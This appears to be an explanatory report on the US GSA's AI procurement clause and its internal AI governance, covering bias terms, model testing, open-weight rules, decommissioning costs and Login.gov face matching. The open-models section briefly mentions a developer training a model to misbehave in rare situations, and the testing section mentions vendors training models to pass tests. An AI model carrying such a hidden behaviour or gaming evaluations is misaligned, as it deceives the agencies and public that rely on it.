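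GSA also helped vendors by excluding their existing proprietary material from the outputs that the government owns, and by letting companies that provide hosting, support, security or maintenance see government data where the contract requires it.

### Accuracy and political bias

Many commenters disliked the unbiased AI principles. BSA called them infeasible, and the coalition of contractors argued that a company reselling someone else's model cannot guarantee that the model is neutral. Two civil liberties groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), also objected in a joint letter with two other organisations.

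GSA largely backed down. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the agency had removed the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments." Contractors must instead make reasonable efforts to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively, and acknowledge uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.

That duty is much more workable because a vendor can test whether a model's output is accurate and indicates uncertainty, whereas people disagree about what counts as neutral on most political questions. Tillipman responded "Hallelujah" but noted that the executive order limits how far GSA can go.

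The final clause still requires contractors to provide, on request, documents and testing methods related to the unbiased AI principles, although GSA deleted its list of the principles. It also still lets the government test a model for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, said she did not know exactly what the phrase meant and worried that officials could use it to reject vendors whose models produced content they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT thought an official could still try to use the accuracy term to pressure a vendor but considered the final clause less open to political abuse than the drafts.

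### Testing, suspension and changes to the model

The government can run automated tests of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses. In the March draft, vendors had to provide the tools for this, and GSA did not have to show vendors the test questions. Keeping the questions secret stops vendors from training their models to pass, but also makes a bad result harder for them to dispute.

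The final version lets an agency suspend use of a model at any time. The June version allowed suspension "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed", which implied that there had to be a performance problem. An agency needs to be able to act at once if it discovers a data leak, but the new wording also makes it easier to drop a vendor for reasons unrelated to its product. A vendor could still sue if the reason was unconstitutional, as Anthropic did successfully.

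AI companies often change their models during a contract, so tests done before the purchase can quickly become outdated. The contractor has seven calendar days to report a material change that makes the model noticeably more biased, less truthful, less safe or worse at its work. The contractor has 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause.

The seven-day rule is weaker than M-25-22 on timing. Vought wanted agencies to hear about new AI features before vendors added them. In GSA's March draft, the seven days began when the contractor identified the harmful change, so an agency could use a worse model for weeks before the contractor had to report it.

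In March, GSA also asked vendors to make reasonable efforts to let agencies use an old model alongside its replacement, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one. Notice that a model will be withdrawn is not much use to an agency that can't try the new one. Law Zava recommends that private buyers copy the final clause's combination of notice, early access and testing.

### Open models and subcontractors

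Some companies let anyone download their AI models. A contractor can run such a model on its own servers, and the developer may not know that the government is using it. This caused the biggest dispute over the June draft, because GSA wanted contractors to pass many of their duties down to the model's developer.

Nvidia, which makes AI chips and publishes its own models, argued that these developers could not comply because they never see the government's data. "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", wrote Bruce Andrews, its chief external affairs officer. Microsoft and Palantir also had concerns about open and third-party models. All three, along with more than 200 other companies, had signed a July letter defending open-weight models. The signatories argued that relying only on closed models is not inherently safe and that open models help users avoid lock-in.

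GSA accepted Nvidia's main point. In the final clause, a company counts as a subcontractor only if it supplies something for the contract and processes, transmits or handles government data. A developer that only posts a model online should therefore have no duties.

The rules on foreign control are less generous. They concern an AI product's origin, ownership and legal jurisdiction, and GSA now applies them differently to three kinds of open AI:

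| Type | What the developer publishes | Must the contractor pass down the foreign-control rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully open model | Architecture, weights, code and data | No |
| Open-LLM component | Source code that anyone may use, modify and share | No |
| Open-weight model | Weights, but not the training code and data | Yes |

(Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it responds.)

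The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small technology firms, had asked GSA to exempt open-weight developers as well. GSA refused, which matters because most of the best-known downloadable models are open-weight. Few companies publish their training data, partly for legal and commercial reasons.

The distinction has some logic. A developer could train a model to behave badly in rare situations, and running the model on an American server would not remove that behaviour. Outsiders are more likely to find the problem if they can inspect the training data and code. But the training data for a large model is too big for anyone to read in full, so the difference in safety may be small.

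Palantir got less of what it wanted. The company had called it "irrational" to hold a platform company responsible for how another company's model behaves. GSA still makes the prime contractor, the company that signs the contract with the government, responsible for carrying out the clause. The contractor must also use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors, while the June draft required only "due diligence". Palantir does benefit from the softer accuracy term, because a platform company can make reasonable efforts to choose and configure a model it did not build.

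GSA's position that platform companies are responsible is harsh on them, but agencies would be worse off without it. An agency often has no contract with the model's developer, so it might otherwise have nobody to hold to the terms.

### What a failed contract costs

If an agency ends an order for cause, meaning that the contractor failed to meet its terms, the contractor may have to pay decommissioning costs, the costs of shutting down and removing the system. This charge comes from the July 2025 executive order and is not in M-25-22. GSA included it in March without a limit, but the final clause limits the contractor's liability to 25% of the affected order.

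Suppose an agency places a $4 million order for an AI system that summarises benefit claims. After an update, the summaries start leaving out medical evidence. The contractor does not report the change and fails to fix it after the agency discovers it through its own tests. The agency ends the order for cause and spends $1.3 million exporting its records and disconnecting the system from its other software. The contractor's share of these costs is capped at $1 million, so the agency has to cover the remaining $300,000. If the work had cost $600,000, the contractor would have owed all of it.

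The cap makes it easier for vendors to price the risk, which probably matters most to small companies. But it gives agencies little protection when the price is very low. If the clause applied to an order under Google's $0.47 OneGov offer, Google would owe at most 12 cents, however much the agency spent to remove Gemini.

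## How does GSA apply the memos to its own use of AI?

OMB's main rules on how agencies, including GSA, use AI are now in M-25-21, which Vought issued on the same day as M-25-22. GSA has published the required plans and set up an approval process that is stricter than OMB's in some respects. It has published much less about how that process has worked for particular systems.

### What M-25-21 requires

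OMB kept the basic structure of M-24-10, including the chief AI officer, the yearly inventory and the governance board chaired by the agency's deputy head. At GSA and the other large agencies, the chief AI officer must be at the senior executive level. These agencies had until September 30, 2025, to publish an AI strategy and a compliance plan.

OMB merged the rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI categories into a single category called high-impact AI. It covers any AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. A use can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision.

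By April 3, 2026, agencies had to follow seven minimum practices for high-impact AI or stop using it. Agencies must test the system before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer human review and appeal when appropriate, and give users and the public a way to comment. M-24-10 had fifteen practices for rights-impacting AI. OMB has since dropped the requirements to notify people of adverse decisions and, where practicable, to let them opt out.

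OMB also exempted pilots of limited scale and duration, if the chief AI officer certifies them and, when possible, people can choose whether to take part. The officer can waive a practice on the same grounds as before, and must recertify each waiver every year. Agencies have to publish a summary of each waiver, but only have to keep a central record of pilot certifications.

### The chief AI officer

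Zachary Whitman was GSA's chief AI officer by June 13, 2024 (GSA, 2024), and still held the post in May 2026. He has also been the agency's chief data scientist and, according to FedScoop's *GSA AI chief* (2025), its chief data officer. GSA's *SI governance* web page, updated on October 16, 2026, describes the job without naming who holds it. The page calls the post "Chief SI Officer" because GSA has started using "super intelligence" as its term for AI.

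At a conference in Reston, Virginia, after the 2025 change of administration, Whitman described GSA as an "enabler" of AI across the federal workforce, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *GSA Positions Itself as a Federal AI ‘Enabler,’ CAIO Says*. He also wanted GSA's own staff to have the best available tools.

Whitman's roles could conflict. Reynolds, in *Dr. Zach Whitman*, credits him with a key part in developing GSAi, the internal chatbot that GSA later turned into USAi. Under GSA's rules, the chief AI officer or a designee independently evaluates each high-impact system. M-25-21 requires a reviewer who had no part in developing the system, so GSA would need someone else to evaluate a high-impact system built on Whitman's platform.

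### How GSA approves a use

The most detailed account of the process is in the AI directive that GSA (2025) signed on November 4, 2025, together with the strategy and compliance plan that Whitman prepared that September. Whitman (2025), in *AI strategies and compliance plan*, filled in the steps for high-impact AI. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. The system owner, who is responsible for the software, registers the proposed use with the AI Oversight Committee, a working group drawn from IT, legal, civil rights and other offices. An executive sponsor normally has to back the request.
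2. The committee places the use in one of four categories: a capability assessment (trying out a tool), a pre-approved application, research and development, or production (real work).
3. The committee checks the use for privacy, security and bias, then makes a decision. The chief AI officer must also approve any production use.
4. If the use is high-impact, the committee sends it to the Evidence-Based Data Governance Executive (EDGE) board for a final decision. Before deployment, GSA also requires an impact statement, an independent evaluation, and a test plan that covers realistic conditions and how people can contest the results.
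5. Once the system is running, staff monitor it and regularly check its output. The owner must register it again every year, and resubmit it after any security or privacy incident.
6. If a high-impact system stops complying, the board and GSA's chief information officer's staff can order its shutdown.

Two tools in GSA's inventory show when the board might get involved. The committee and the chief AI officer could probably approve the first themselves, a chatbot that helps staff search the agency's leasing guidance. The second, still in development, would assess the risk of buying from particular companies. It might not be high-impact if contracting officers treated its ratings as background information, but the case for sending it to the board would be much stronger if the ratings effectively determined which companies could sell to the government.

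The monitoring step was probably incomplete when Whitman wrote the plan. He said GSA had automated alerts for systems that broke the rules, but was still developing a strategy to monitor AI behaviour better and evaluating monitoring tools for generative AI.

### Who chairs the board?

GSA's documents are inconsistent about who chairs its AI governance board. In the September 2025 strategy, Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer and chief data officer, wrote that the chief AI officer chairs the board, then that the chief data officer and the deputy administrator co-chair it. In the compliance plan, he named the deputy administrator as chair and himself as co-chair.

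The November directive has the same problem, because GSA told the chief AI officer to chair the board but elsewhere called the officer its co-chair. The current directive, which GSA (2026) signed on March 11, 2026, does not settle which is correct because its public web page has no section on roles.

The compliance plan is probably right about who chairs the board, since its account fits M-25-21 and GSA's 2024 arrangements. The chief AI officer already approves every production use, so if the same person also chaired the board, the second review of high-impact uses would be less independent.

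Deputy Administrator Stephen Ehikian left in September 2025 to run an AI company, as reported in FedScoop's *Stephen Ehikian leaves GSA to lead enterprise AI firm*, and Michael Lynch took over the job on January 20, 2026. GSA has not made clear who led the board in between. When it announced Lynch's appointment, GSA said he would "champion" its AI strategy, so even a board with the right chair is not entirely separate from the people promoting AI.

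### What changed in GSA's plans

GSA's *Artificial intelligence compliance plan* (2024) relied on directive 2185.1A, from June 2024. The AI Safety Team assessed each use against the M-24-10 definitions and made a recommendation, and the board decided whether to approve rights-impacting and safety-impacting uses.

The 2025 plan kept this structure and replaced the two categories with high-impact AI, although one heading still uses the old terms. GSA later renamed the Safety Team the AI Oversight Committee. Another copy of the 2025 plan, *Artificial intelligence compliance plan*, has the old name, so GSA apparently updated the name in the plan without changing the plan's date.

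GSA seems to have kept some protections that OMB dropped. Whitman listed "additional requirements for higher-impact AI", including notifying people whom the AI negatively affects and, where practicable, letting them opt out. These requirements closely resemble the M-24-10 rules for rights-impacting AI. But Whitman did not define "higher-impact", so it is unclear when GSA has to meet the requirements.

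GSA's rules exempt more research than M-25-21 does. The memo exempts basic and applied research, but not research meant to produce a particular application for an agency. GSA exempted high-impact AI used for "research and development purposes" without that limit. As of September 2025, GSA had not waived any minimum practice.

Whitman also promised a new directive by December 29, 2025, numbered 2185.2 and titled *Accelerating Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence at GSA*. GSA issued a directive almost eight weeks early, but numbered it 2185.1B and kept the old title, *Use of Artificial Intelligence at GSA*. In March 2026, on the last day OMB had given agencies to update their procurement policies, GSA replaced it with 2185.1C to take account of M-26-04. GSA (2026) still used the old title in June, but the directive now has the promised one. GSA seems to have quietly dropped the number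 2185.2, which matters little if the rules are in place.

Both the 2025 and 2026 versions exempt common commercial products with embedded AI if GSA does not buy them mainly for the AI. GSA's new contract clause is broader and covers office software with LLM features.

### Login.gov face matching

Login.gov is GSA's sign-in service for government websites, with more than 100 million users. Some agencies only need to know that the same person is signing in each time. Others need proof of who the person is, often because the website gives access to benefits or sensitive records.

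For those agencies, a user can upload pictures of the front and back of a driver's licence or other state ID. If the agency requires it, the user also takes a selfie. An outside company's software checks that the ID looks genuine, that the selfie comes from a live person, and that the face matches the portrait on the ID. This is one-to-one matching, which does not search a database of faces.

OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it uses biometrics to control access to online services for benefits. In GSA's strategy, Whitman listed Login.gov's face matching as high-impact.

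GSA had good reason to be cautious about facial matching technology. In 2022 it reported that major commercial products wrongly rejected African Americans at disproportionately high rates, according to FedScoop's *GSA tests find facial matching tech has 'disproportionately high' false rejection rates*. But GSA claimed that Login.gov met a federal identity standard requiring a physical or biometric comparison, though the service had never included one. BTW Media reports the inspector general's finding that GSA had billed agencies over $10 million for the service through May 2022.

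GSA then worked with outside researchers to test five commercial products on nearly 4,000 volunteers. They tested the whole process, including taking the pictures and checking the ID, because a person can fail before the software compares any faces.

Biometric Update's *GSA equity test shows selfie biometrics effective if you pick the right* reported that two of the five products GSA tested performed equitably across demographic groups and two did not. One of the two inequitable products rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often. The fifth product wrongly rejected 53.1% of genuine users, with a margin of error of 8.2 percentage points.

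One of the equitable products still had a high error rate, rejecting 10.5% of genuine users. Out of 1,000 applicants with valid IDs, that product would turn away about 105, and the worst product would turn away about 531.

The researchers gave the products code names such as Wombat and Badger. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) identified the participating companies from an earlier GSA privacy document. They included LexisNexis and Socure, which Login.gov now uses. Because of the code names, the public cannot tell whether these suppliers did well or badly, and their products may have changed since the tests.

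In October 2024, GSA began offering optional face matching to agencies across the government. Government Executive's *GSA's Login to offer face recognition to customer agencies* (2024) said an independent assessor had certified that it met the federal standard. That was an improvement on the earlier false claim, but certification does not show how often the software rejects genuine users.

Someone the software wrongly rejects may be able to prove their identity in person at a post office. When Login.gov suspects fraud, its anti-fraud staff can review the case and clear the user, according to GSA's *Login.gov Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026). The staff can use the person's data for up to a year, or longer during an investigation. Both options provide the human review that M-25-21 calls for, though going to a post office is a significant burden for some people.

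GSA completed the privacy assessment on March 10, 2026, less than four weeks before OMB's deadline for high-impact AI. M-25-21 also requires an AI impact assessment, but agencies do not have to publish it. Error rates by demographic group for Login.gov's current users would be more useful to the public than another description of the process.

### The inventory

GSA listed 49 AI uses in its 2025 inventory, last updated on April 28, 2026:

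| Stage | Uses |
|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | 29 |
| Pilot | 3 |
| Deployed | 17 |

The total leaves out some off-the-shelf products, which GSA lists in a separate file. One of the 49 entries also covers a group of low-risk uses, so the number is only a rough measure of how much AI the agency uses.

Many of the tools help staff search documents, answer questions or handle contract paperwork. GSA's *Evaluating Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) chat tools* found that 35% of employees used the agency's internal chatbot at least once in its first five weeks.

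GSA's inventory is small compared with those of the largest users. The Department of Health and Human Services reported 447 uses, about nine times as many as GSA, and agencies across the government reported 445 high-impact uses, according to Government Executive (2026).

It is harder to tell how many of GSA's uses are high-impact. GSA's *AI use case inventory* (2025), an earlier version of the table now on its website, had a column showing whether each use affected rights or safety. The current table has no such column, so it doesn't give this information even for Login.gov. FedScoop found that agencies vary widely in how they disclose high-impact uses. GSA could easily improve its disclosure by restoring the column.

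### Outside audits

Auditors have paid more attention to GSA's technology in general than to how it governs AI. None of the ten latest items on the GSA Office of Inspector General's *Audit Reports* page, dated August 27 to November 10, 2026, is specifically about the agency's AI.

On October 27, the inspector general reported that GSA had improperly exposed sensitive but unclassified information in its Google Drive. The finding may be relevant to GSA's use of AI because the agency uses Gemini in Google Workspace, and an AI assistant could make badly protected files easier for staff to find.

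The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has reviewed Login.gov, though without focusing mainly on its AI. GAO's *Identity Verification* (2025) recommended that GSA show it was testing the service's data backups, and GSA agreed, according to FEDweek. In January 2026, GAO included GSA in a review of how agencies buy AI, a separate question from whether GSA's own high-impact systems meet OMB's minimum practices.
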